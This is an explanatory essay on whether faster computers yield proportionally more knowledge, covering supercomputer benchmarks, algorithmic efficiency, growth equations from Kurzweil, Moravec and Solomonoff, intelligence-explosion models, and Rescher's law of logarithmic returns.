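# Does faster computing bring proportionally more knowledge? Speed, efficiency and application

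## Computing speed, knowledge and how one can depend on the other

Computers have grown faster almost continuously since the 1950s, but economists, computer scientists, philosophers of science and forecasters of artificial intelligence disagree about how much knowledge the added speed brings. Some forecasts assume that doubling speed doubles discovery, while others assume a much smaller gain. If a laboratory replaces its computer with one that is 1,000 times faster, how much more will its researchers know?

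In 2008 the Jaguar computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee passed one petaflop, or a million billion arithmetic operations per second, according to the Department of Energy's *Launching a New Class of U.S. Supercomputing*. In May 2022 a later Oak Ridge machine, Frontier, reached 1.102 exaflops, or about 1.1 billion billion operations per second, according to *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022), an announcement by TOP500, the body that ranks the world's supercomputers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* estimates that if everyone on earth did one addition per second, they would need four years to match one second of Frontier's work.

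The department had been preparing for such machines since 2016 through its Exascale Computing Project, which reworked dozens of scientific programs (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, *Exascale Modeling of Advanced Particle Accelerators*, 2023). One of them, WarpX, simulates accelerators that use plasma to speed up particles. Diachin (2024), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, reported that WarpX on Frontier outperformed a 2016 baseline more than 500-fold, and that physicists could now simulate tens of consecutive accelerator stages instead of one. Depending on the measure, the gain is about 1,000-fold in operations since 2008, 500-fold in simulation performance since 2016, or tens-fold in the number of consecutive stages. None of these figures measures what physicists know about accelerators, and the accelerator itself is still only a simulated prototype.

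### Speed, compute and efficiency

Computing speed is the number of operations a machine performs per second, and writers often state it per dollar. Compute is the total number of operations used for a task, which equals speed times the number of machines times the time they run. The Frontier supercomputer performs roughly 10²³ operations in a day. A one-petaflop machine would need three years to perform the same number, and few research groups would wait that long for one calculation.

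Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, a trend now known as Moore's law. Physical limits on transistor size have since slowed this trend, as Zewe reported in *Q&A* (2022), an interview with the MIT researcher Neil Thompson.

Computing power can grow faster than chips improve because buyers can add machines and use more electricity. Frontier draws around 30 megawatts, compared with at most 7 for Jaguar. Purchases have grown fastest in AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Conventional supercomputing gets less of the new hardware. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 ranking of the top 500, the fewest since the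 list began in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same result with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. OpenDSA's textbook chapter *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* compares a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. For 1,024 items, the first needs 1,048,576 steps and the second needs 10,240, about 100 times fewer on any machine. For a million items, the second would need over 50,000 times fewer, so the gain from a better algorithm can depend heavily on the size of the job.

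Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress. It is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date. If methods halve the compute needed for a fixed result every T years, then

effective compute = C × 2^((Y − Y₀)/T)

where C is the actual number of operations, Y the current year and Y₀ the starting year. Ho and colleagues estimated T from the prediction errors of over 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate was 8.4 months, with a wide range of uncertainty. At that pace, a model trained in 2023 had about seven times the effective compute of one trained in 2021 with the same number of operations.

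As in the textbook case, a single number can't fully describe the gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured efficiency gains in language models depend strongly on how much compute the models use and which older method they are compared with. An innovation that saves a great deal of compute in a very large training run may save little in a small one. A figure for "effective compute" therefore needs a scale and a reference method as well as a date, but many published figures give only the date.

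### What counts as more knowledge

Computing operations are easy to count, but knowledge has no agreed unit, so comparing the two requires a stand-in for knowledge. Historians and philosophers of science have counted published findings, or only those that experts judge first-rate. Meteorologists measure the error of their forecasts. Game-playing programs receive an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses against rated opponents. Mathematicians and AI developers count the problems solved on a fixed list. AI evaluators also use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

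*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses several such measures: Elo ratings for chess and Go, errors in degrees Fahrenheit for temperature forecasts, the share of successful wells for oil exploration and, for proteins, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one. These all measure how well a system performs, and a chess program can gain hundreds of Elo points without anybody learning a new principle of chess. Counts of findings do measure additions to knowledge, but they give a trivial finding the same weight as a major one unless somebody sorts them. People dispute whether diminishing returns are partly a result of the unit chosen.

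A second ambiguity is whether "more knowledge" refers to the stock, which is everything known at a given date, or the rate, which is how much people add to it per year. A field might have 10,000 findings and gain 100 a year. If a faster computer raises the yearly gain a thousand-fold, to 100,000, the stock after one year is 110,000, or 11 times its old size. It would be correct to report either a thousand-fold increase in the rate or an eleven-fold increase in the stock.

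In economics, an ordinary production function relates inputs such as labor, capital and computing to an output, while an ideas production function relates inputs to the rate at which knowledge accumulates. Thompson and colleagues considered using an ideas production function because a system's skill somewhat resembles accumulated knowledge. They chose an ordinary one because an ideas production function has to track performance per unit of input, which their data do not measure. Their results therefore show how good a forecast or a chess program becomes with more compute, but do not directly measure the pace of discovery in meteorology.

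### Three shapes of return

Most positions in the debate can be written as one of three formulas relating compute, C, to the result, R, measured in any chosen unit. Under proportional returns, R = aC, where a is a constant, so doubling the compute doubles the result. Under power-law returns, R = aCᵏ, where the exponent k is fixed. Returns diminish if k is below 1, and if k = ½ the result grows as the square root of compute. Under logarithmic returns, R = a + b log₁₀C, so each tenfold rise in compute adds the same amount, b.

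| Rise in compute | Proportional | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 times the result | 3.2 times | 1 step of size b |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 times | 32 times | 3 steps |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 6 steps |

The logarithmic column lists additions, while the others list multiples, and the size of three steps depends on the case. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold rise in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of temperature forecasts three days ahead. Three tenfold steps would then correspond to a drop of about one degree.

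The formulas also differ in how much a small increase in computing improves the result. Thompson told Zewe that a first computer makes a big difference and that going from 100 computers to 101 makes a much smaller one. With proportional returns, the 101st computer still adds 1 percent to the result. With square-root returns it adds about half a percent, and with logarithmic returns it adds about 0.004 of the gain from a tenfold increase in computing.

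The contrast becomes harder to see over time because compute has grown exponentially. If compute doubles every two years, a proportional result also doubles every two years, a square-root result doubles every four, and a logarithmic result rises by the same amount each year. Someone who plotted the logarithmic result by year would see steady progress and might miss that each equal step took ten times as much compute as the one before. Thompson and colleagues make the related point that fast enough growth in an input can outweigh its diminishing returns, and they see a danger in what happens when that growth slows.

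### How the method sets the shape

The shape of the relationship between computing speed and knowledge often depends on the procedure the computer runs. Computer scientists describe a procedure by its running time, the number of steps it needs for a problem of size n, where n might be the number of records to sort or stops on a delivery route. According to OpenDSA, most people who get a faster computer use it to run a bigger problem rather than to run the same problem in less time. Their gain is therefore how much larger a problem they can solve in the same time.

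If a machine becomes s times faster and a method needs nᵖ steps for a problem of size n, the largest problem it can solve in the same time grows by a factor of s^(1/p). With s = 1,000, a method that needs n² steps can handle a problem 31.6 times larger, and one that needs n³ steps a problem 10 times larger. For a method that needs 2ⁿ steps, the faster machine adds log₂s to the size instead of multiplying it, which is about ten more elements (9.97) when s = 1,000. If the old machine could handle 1,000 elements in an hour, the new one can handle 1,010. These figures go back to a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson, whose table UBC's *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces.

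Both patterns occur in practice. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and according to Thompson and colleagues, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. A machine 1,000 times faster can therefore make the grid ten times finer in each direction, a power law with an exponent of one third. Chess programs search through possible moves. If each player has ten moves to choose from at every turn, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. A machine 1,000 times faster can therefore look three turns further ahead, which is the logarithmic pattern. Real programs can look somewhat further because they discard unpromising moves early.

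Running time depends on the method, however, and someone may find a better method for the same problem. For about 25 years, many computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that any method for 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported. The limit of ten more elements therefore applies to particular methods and does not show that faster machines will always be of little help with the problem itself.

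Problem size is also different from knowledge. A weather grid ten times finer can resolve mountain ranges that a coarse one blurs, but the forecast still depends on that morning's instrument observations.

### From operations to use

Before a faster machine helps anyone know or do something new, its operations must be available, programs must use them well, the calculations must yield results, and people must apply the results.

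Much of a supercomputer's rated speed can be lost at the very start, when it runs programs that resemble scientific work. According to TOP500 (2026), LineShine, a Chinese machine that ranked first among supercomputers in June 2026, reaches 2.198 exaflops on the standard test, a large set of linear equations that suits such hardware. On a second test, HPCG, which moves much more data and more closely resembles many scientific simulations, it reaches 22 petaflops, or 1 percent of that speed. Scott Atchley, who led the evaluation of Frontier's hardware, said in Oak Ridge's own account that the standard score does not necessarily measure what science a machine can do.

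Programmers can recover much of this. For nine applications in the Exascale Computing Project, Diachin listed gains of 70 to 3,467 times in scientific work done, compared with the machines of about 2016. Oak Ridge's main computer at that time, Titan, ran at 27 petaflops, so Frontier's raw advantage over it was only about 40-fold. The teams had rewritten their programs for the new processors, and the totals include improvements in both methods and hardware. Thompson told Zewe that the same happens in weather forecasting, where people constantly redesign their algorithms to exploit machines 10 or 100 times more powerful. It is therefore hard to attribute the gains to speed or ingenuity alone.

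If each stage's output follows a power law in its input, the exponents multiply. In a hypothetical example, useful operations rise as available operations to the power 0.9, and results rise as the square root of useful operations. A machine 1,000 times faster would deliver about 500 times the useful operations and 22 times the results. A stage that does not speed up with computing can limit the results however fast the other stages become.

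How soon results are put to use varies just as widely. About 96 percent of the US population relies on forecasts from the national weather agency, directly or through other services, according to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite, so a better forecast reaches its users within hours. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, if confirmed, will probably take longer to find a use. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who first proposed the hypothesis, told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

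There are four competing views on how much of a gain in computing speed becomes knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the idea into equations, holds that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed. Others, including the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, hold that each further step of important knowledge takes more effort than the last, which Rescher stated as a law of logarithmic returns. Many computer scientists argue that better methods have mattered more than faster machines, and that a laboratory gains more from a new algorithm than from a new computer. The fourth view is that knowledge is limited mostly by the data and experiments available to the computer and by what people do with the results.

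## The view that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed

The case for proportional returns is clearest for a researcher whose mind runs on a computer. If the computer becomes twice as fast, the researcher has twice as many thoughts in a year and might make twice as many discoveries. If some of those discoveries lead to a faster computer, the researcher speeds up again. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, pictured a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium.

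This argument holds that faster computers add to knowledge faster and that added knowledge makes computers faster. Kurzweil and several computer scientists wrote each claim as an equation and worked out the resulting growth. They mostly agreed that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing speed, but they disagreed about how much each addition to knowledge increases that speed.

### Kurzweil's equations

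Kurzweil's model has three variables: V is computing speed per dollar, W is "world knowledge" and t is time. He gave its fullest form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It starts from two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so the more people know, the faster they learn. The solution is exponential growth:

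W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, for example, both knowledge and speed double about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law.

Kurzweil considered V = c₁W a cautious assumption. He argued that innovations usually multiply one another's effects, so a better circuit design and a better processor layout together raise speed by the product of their separate gains.

Kurzweil defined W in these equations as knowledge of how to design and build computers, so the model contains nothing about medicine or physics. He wrote that similar formulas hold for other information-based technologies, but he worked out only the case of computing. In his 2001 essay, he also granted that hardware as powerful as a brain would not automatically have human abilities, because the software matters as well. Using the model to forecast knowledge in general requires assuming that other fields turn computing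 into findings at a similar rate.

Simple exponential growth did not fit Kurzweil's data. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To explain the shortening, he added spending on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

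dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is now W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), a double exponential, whose percentage growth rate rises exponentially. Kurzweil used a curve of this kind, fitted to the twentieth-century data, to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049.

The data support the shape of this curve better than the equations behind it. In the model, the percentage growth rate of speed is proportional to N, the amount spent on computing. The doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, and spending should have tripled too. But Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, and spending on calculating machines in 1930 was far less than a third of that. The growth rate evidently rose far more slowly than spending did, which suggests diminishing returns to spending.

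Kurzweil knew that a slightly different equation, dW/dt = Wᵃ with a greater than 1, makes knowledge (W) infinite at a definite date. He rejected this result because matter and energy appear to be finite and because past trends matched a double exponential. He preferred to add a smaller term, W log W, by analogy with computer networks. When the number of internet users doubles, he reasoned, the network becomes more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable. The resulting equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, again gives a double exponential. The analogy is loose, however, because it concerns a network's value to its users, not how quickly computers add to knowledge.

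Kurzweil answered the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources by arguing that each computing technology follows an S-shaped curve and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such technology and expected its progress under Moore's law to end by 2019. He did not expect the physical limits of computation to matter before 2100. Moore's law has slowed, and total computing has kept growing partly because of extra machines and electricity, which raise N in Kurzweil's model rather than V.

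### Moravec's and Solomonoff's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tried a stronger connection between knowledge (W) and computing speed (V) in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that V = exp(W), so each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If every innovation doubles speed, ten innovations make computers 1,024 times faster. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who wrote about a coming technological "singularity", a term that in mathematics means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite.

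Moravec left out all constants, so his units of time are arbitrary. He first supposed that a fixed number of people do all the research without computers, so knowledge grows at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, with time counting up from a negative number toward zero. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −½ and 4 at t = −¼. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec thought the most realistic case was that people continue at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V. Speed then grows much as in Moore's law for a long time but still becomes infinite at t = 0.

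Moravec later called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so innovations do not all multiply one another. Searching through more knowledge may also take more computing. He therefore tried weaker connections and found that V = exp(√W) still leads to infinity, while V = W gives only exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's basic model. V = W² also leads to infinity, which surprised Moravec because he had expected such a weak connection to give slower growth. He considered the square because the speed of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge.

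Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, combined both relationships into a single equation, dx/dt = x^(1+1/n), where x starts at 1. Its solution, x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 therefore makes x infinite in finite time. With an exponent of 1.1, this happens at t = 10. This growth would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth in early measurements, since x is 2.87 at t = 1, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. By t = 5, x is 1,024, compared with 148.

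Moravec also found a narrow range of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which has the same form as Kurzweil's network equation, gives a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Squaring the factor in parentheses makes the solution reach infinity at a finite date again.

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, had reached a similar result much earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the moment when machines can solve problems about as well as people in fields such as computer science. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x for computing power per dollar, and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His equations were

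dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Money buys artificial researchers, and the number of researchers determines how fast computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant A so that a community of today's size (c = 1) doubles computing power per dollar every four years. A community twice as large would double it in two years.

The community becomes infinite in under 5 years if R = 1, that is, if a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of all human computer scientists. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth just over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the process take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

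### Infinite answers and rising spending

Solomonoff did not expect an infinite number of researchers. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he thought the doubtful assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. For the 11-year case, he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, took the same position after reviewing more than a dozen growth models. He pointed out that equations for gravity also contain infinities, and physicists still use them where they fit. A growth model that reaches infinity in 2050 might describe 2030 well. He noted that some economists rule out such models by choosing equations that can't produce infinite knowledge, and he considered this unwarranted for a model that only has to hold for a limited time.

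Kurzweil's equations assume that spending on computing, N, grows at a steady rate regardless of what anyone discovers. Sandberg saw no clear reason for this, since knowledge helps the economy grow and a larger economy can pay for more computers. If N rose in proportion to knowledge, W, the rate of discovery would be proportional to W², and the model would reach the infinity that Kurzweil rejected. Sandberg wrote that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because spending that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would still give a double exponential. But spending that rose with even a small fixed power of knowledge would produce the infinity.

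All these equations treat the feedback as continuous, but engineers must design, build and start using a chip before it can help design the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, knowledge can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. For knowledge to become infinite, the rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

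Ord thought it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the way developers train a large AI model takes months. He thought it more plausible that growth would accelerate for a while and then settle into a faster exponential. Below, "explosive" describes equations that reach infinity at a finite date, though something would presumably interrupt the real process first.

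### Does twice the speed bring twice the discovery?

Kurzweil, Moravec and Solomonoff gave far more attention to how knowledge speeds up computers than to how computers produce knowledge. Moravec's main evidence on how computers produce knowledge came from the history of AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex gray patches and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to allow a rough sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS to let a machine find objects in clutter.

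Programs for reading printed text also improved as computers became faster. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed after computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec compared the human retina with robot vision programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that human performance would need about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

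These examples are good evidence that slow hardware held AI back, but they do not show proportional returns. In the vision examples, each new ability took about ten times the speed of the last, so the number of abilities would rise logarithmically with speed. Programming methods also changed along with the hardware. Moravec wrote that the best programs at 1 MIPS were finely handcrafted, while those at 100 MIPS relied on learning. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that the article made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive, but he faulted Moravec for not anticipating objections.

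The philosopher David Chalmers examined a related assumption, which he called a proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in the same proportion. Under this thesis, if people can build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the 49th system will be over 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis needs to hold only over a limited range like this one.

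Chalmers also described how proportionality could fail. A 10 percent gain might bring only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 percent. He still found proportionality plausible, because fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to produce very large differences in what they design. For example, an average person, unlike Alan Turing, would not have designed a computer. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

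Chalmers's thesis gives only limited support to the view that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed. It relates a designer's intelligence to the intelligence of what it designs, and a faster computer running the same program is not necessarily a better designer. Chalmers thought software, not hardware, was the biggest obstacle to AI.

The programmer Hal Finney directly challenged Moravec's discovery equation in a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Hans Moravec*. Discussing the model in which V = W² and knowledge grows in proportion to V, he thought it unlikely that the growth of knowledge could stay proportional to total computing power. He expected returns to diminish, and coordination to waste more effort as the number of computers and people increased.

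Billy Brown answered two days later that returns would not diminish "anytime soon". He argued that engineers can get around a physical obstacle in many ways when making faster computers, as they can when making factories more efficient, but have less freedom when making faster airplanes. On coordination, he argued that the trend ran the other way, because automation was replacing slow dealings between people with increasingly efficient exchanges between programs. He saw no hard limit until the time light takes to travel between components becomes the main source of delay.

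Brown's comparison with factories concerns how easily engineers can keep making computers faster. It does not address Finney's main point, which was his doubt that faster computers would produce proportionally more knowledge. Brown's reply about coordination does bear on discovery, and Solomonoff had already taken a similar argument further. In an afterthought to his 1985 essay, he argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would raise its scientific productivity by much more than n. He reasoned that two scientists can exchange ideas only through the narrow channel of language, while each part of one large machine would have rapid access to everything in the other parts.

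Existing supercomputers give Finney's argument some support, since the Chinese machine LineShine loses 99 percent of its standard test speed on work that moves more data. But if the loss stayed at 99 percent as machines grew, it would only make the constant c₂ smaller, and discovery would remain proportional to speed. Finney's argument holds only if the percentage lost increases with machine size.

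### When diminishing returns prevent explosive growth

We can test how much this dispute matters by replacing dW/dt = V with dW/dt = Vᵇ. When b = 1, the rate of discovery is proportional to speed, and when b = ½, it rises with the square root of speed. Finney holds that b is below 1, while Solomonoff's afterthought implies that it is above 1.

With V = W, the equation becomes dW/dt = Wᵇ. If W starts at 1 and b is below 1, the solution is

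W = (1 + (1 − b)t)^(1/(1−b))

This growth is polynomial, meaning that knowledge rises as a fixed power of time and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. Knowledge eventually rises as t² when b = ½ and as t¹⁰ when b = 0.9. Even when b = 0.9, the percentage growth rate has halved by t = 10. Exponential growth in Kurzweil's basic model therefore depends on b being exactly 1, and it ends if b stays below 1.

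With V = W², the equation becomes dW/dt = W²ᵇ. At b = ½ the two exponents cancel and knowledge grows exponentially. Growth is explosive for any b above ½ and polynomial for any b below it. Finney could therefore be right about diminishing returns, and the model he criticized could still produce an explosion. At b = 0.6, for example, computers 1,000 times faster would speed up discovery only 63-fold, but knowledge would become infinite at t = 5.

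With V = exp(W), the equation becomes dW/dt = exp(bW). If W starts at 0, the solution is

W = −(1/b) ln(1 − bt)

Knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/b for every positive b, and a very small b only delays this. Each equal step in knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor. This multiplies the rate of discovery by a smaller fixed factor, still greater than 1, so each step takes less time than the one before.

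| Returns to speed (b) | V = W | V = W² | V = exp(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | infinite at t = 1 | infinite at t = 1 |
| 0.9 | rises as t¹⁰ | infinite at t = 1.25 | infinite at t = 1.11 |
| ½ | rises as t² | exponential | infinite at t = 2 |
| ¼ | rises as t^(4/3) | rises as t² | infinite at t = 4 |

Each case in the table starts with V = 1. The explosion in the last column is mostly in speed. With b = 0.1, computers are 10²⁰ times faster by t = 9.9, but W has risen only from 0 to 46.

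If V = Wᵃ, growth is polynomial when a × b is below 1, exponential when it equals 1 and explosive when it is above 1, so a matters as much as b. The history of chips gives some indication of the size of a. Moravec's V = exp(W) explains Moore's law if a constant number of researchers add to knowledge at a constant rate. But Ord noted that Moore's law has needed increasing amounts of labor and capital. This suggests that knowledge of chipmaking grew faster than at a constant rate, and that each addition brought less speed than Moravec's formula implies.

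If research effort, and knowledge with it, doubles every ten years while computing speed doubles every two, speed rises as the fifth power of knowledge (a = 5), and growth is explosive for any b above 0.2. At that threshold, computers 1,000 times faster would need to speed up discovery only about fourfold. The figures are hypothetical, and a would fall if chipmakers reached physical limits, but they show how weak the returns to speed can be without ending exponential growth.

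Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have since extended the same reasoning to several fields of research at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They modeled an economy in which progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Growth could therefore be explosive even if b is below 1, as long as knowledge has a strong enough effect on speed or spending.

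## The view that returns to computing diminish

The equations above represent diminishing returns by a number, b, whose value is simply assumed, whether 0.9 or ½. The philosophers, economists and computer scientists who expect returns to diminish have tried to explain why they do and to measure how quickly. Most studied research effort in general, meaning people, money and instruments. Their results apply to faster computers to the extent that computers take over the work of people and instruments.

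### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Rescher's argument rests on a distinction between information and knowledge. In *Epistemology*, Rescher (2003) counted everything recorded in a field as information. He suggested measuring it by the bulk of the field's publications, or by the working days or money that went into them. He counted only the important part of this information as knowledge, which includes the theory of relativity but not information about a person's preference for pink over purple.

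He judged a finding's importance by how much it adds compared with what the field already has. If I is the existing information and ΔI the addition, the importance is ΔI/I. Ten new pages add a tenth to a literature of 100 pages, but a literature of a million pages needs 100,000 new ones to grow by a tenth. Adding up these proportional steps gives

K = log I

where K is knowledge. Each tenfold rise in information adds the same amount of knowledge. Rescher compared this to the game of Twenty Questions. Every yes-or-no answer doubles the number of things a player can tell apart, so 20 answers can pick out one thing from about a million. The answers correspond to knowledge and the million possibilities to information.

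The logarithm in this derivation comes from Rescher's definition of importance, so the formula alone can't show that discovery gets harder. He also gave a physical reason why it would. Once researchers have made the main findings that one generation of instruments allows, they need higher voltages, more extreme temperatures or more accurate measurements, and each new level of equipment costs far more than the last. He quoted the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that "with every advance [in science] the difficulty of the task is increased". This argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines importance, but it doesn't lead to a particular formula either, because costs might double or rise tenfold with each level of equipment.

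Rescher argued in *Quality Retardation* (2006) that the number of findings grows more slowly the more important they are. The scientific literature has doubled about every 15 years for two centuries. He estimated that important results doubled perhaps every 30 years and that the most fundamental discoveries arrived at a constant rate. On these figures, the literature would grow about 1,000-fold in 150 years and the stock of important results 32-fold, while the number of fundamental discoveries per year would stay the same. Routine findings grow in proportion to effort, important ones roughly as its square root, and fundamental ones as its logarithm.

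He confused two of these rules when he wrote that doubling knowledge takes four times the information. That is true if knowledge grows as the square root of information. If it grows as the logarithm (K = log₁₀ I), doubling knowledge from 2 to 4 means going from 100 units of information to 10,000, and doubling it again to 8 requires 100 million units in total.

Rescher's evidence for a constant rate of first-rate discovery is thin. He cited the size of encyclopedias, the number of awards such as Nobel Prizes, and the number of recognized branches of science. But the Nobel committees award at most one prize per field each year, however much scientists discover. And in Rescher's own example, the number of branches grew about as fast as the literature. The US National Science Foundation listed 90 specialties in physics in 1954 and 210 in 1970. Rescher also used citations to estimate importance,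 but a reviewer of his later book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that authors may cite a work often because they want to discredit it. The reviewer also suspected that Rescher changed his notion of knowledge to suit the law he was defending.

### A test on nineteenth-century science

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people who contributed to each field with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithm fitted both fields except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better. If a field grows from 100 contributors to 10,000, its first-rate contributors increase tenfold under a square-root law and only double under K = log I.

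The results for mathematics in this test were much like those for physics. That is a problem for Rescher's explanation, since nineteenth-century mathematicians did not need higher voltages or more accurate thermometers. If returns diminished in mathematics too, expensive instruments can't be the only cause.

The relationship was also less regular than a law would imply. The ratio between growth in effort and growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of leading mathematicians, he found constant or even increasing returns, which he described as scientific mass production. This agrees with Rescher's claim that routine results keep pace with effort, but it also means that whether the same century of mathematics shows diminishing returns depends on what one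 counts.

### A derivation from the difficulty of problems

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who studied how to set research priorities, arrived at the same logarithmic law that Rescher had inferred from the history of science. In *Areas of endeavour*, he started from a simple model of a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work it takes) and a benefit.

He assumed that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumed that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, and that no single discovery outweighs all the others. Suppose a field has ten problems at each of four levels of difficulty and researchers solve the easiest first:

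| Days per problem | Days for all ten | Total days so far | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 | 40 |

Each tenfold increase in total work yields about ten more solved problems. If the computer doing the work becomes 1,000 times faster, it solves about 30 more problems in the same time, not 1,000 times as many.

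Researchers often don't know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt therefore also considered a field whose researchers divide their work equally among all its unsolved problems. His example has 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. The researchers have solved 16 after 200 units of work, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Returns still diminish, but more slowly than a logarithm would imply, because effort concentrates on the few problems that remain. Cotton-Barratt thought this concentration was mostly an artefact of the model, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

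In this example, researchers who knew which problems were easy and worked from easiest to hardest would solve 49 with the first 200 units, three times as many as those who divided their work equally. They would need only about 1,000 units to solve the 80 or so problems that otherwise take 2,000.

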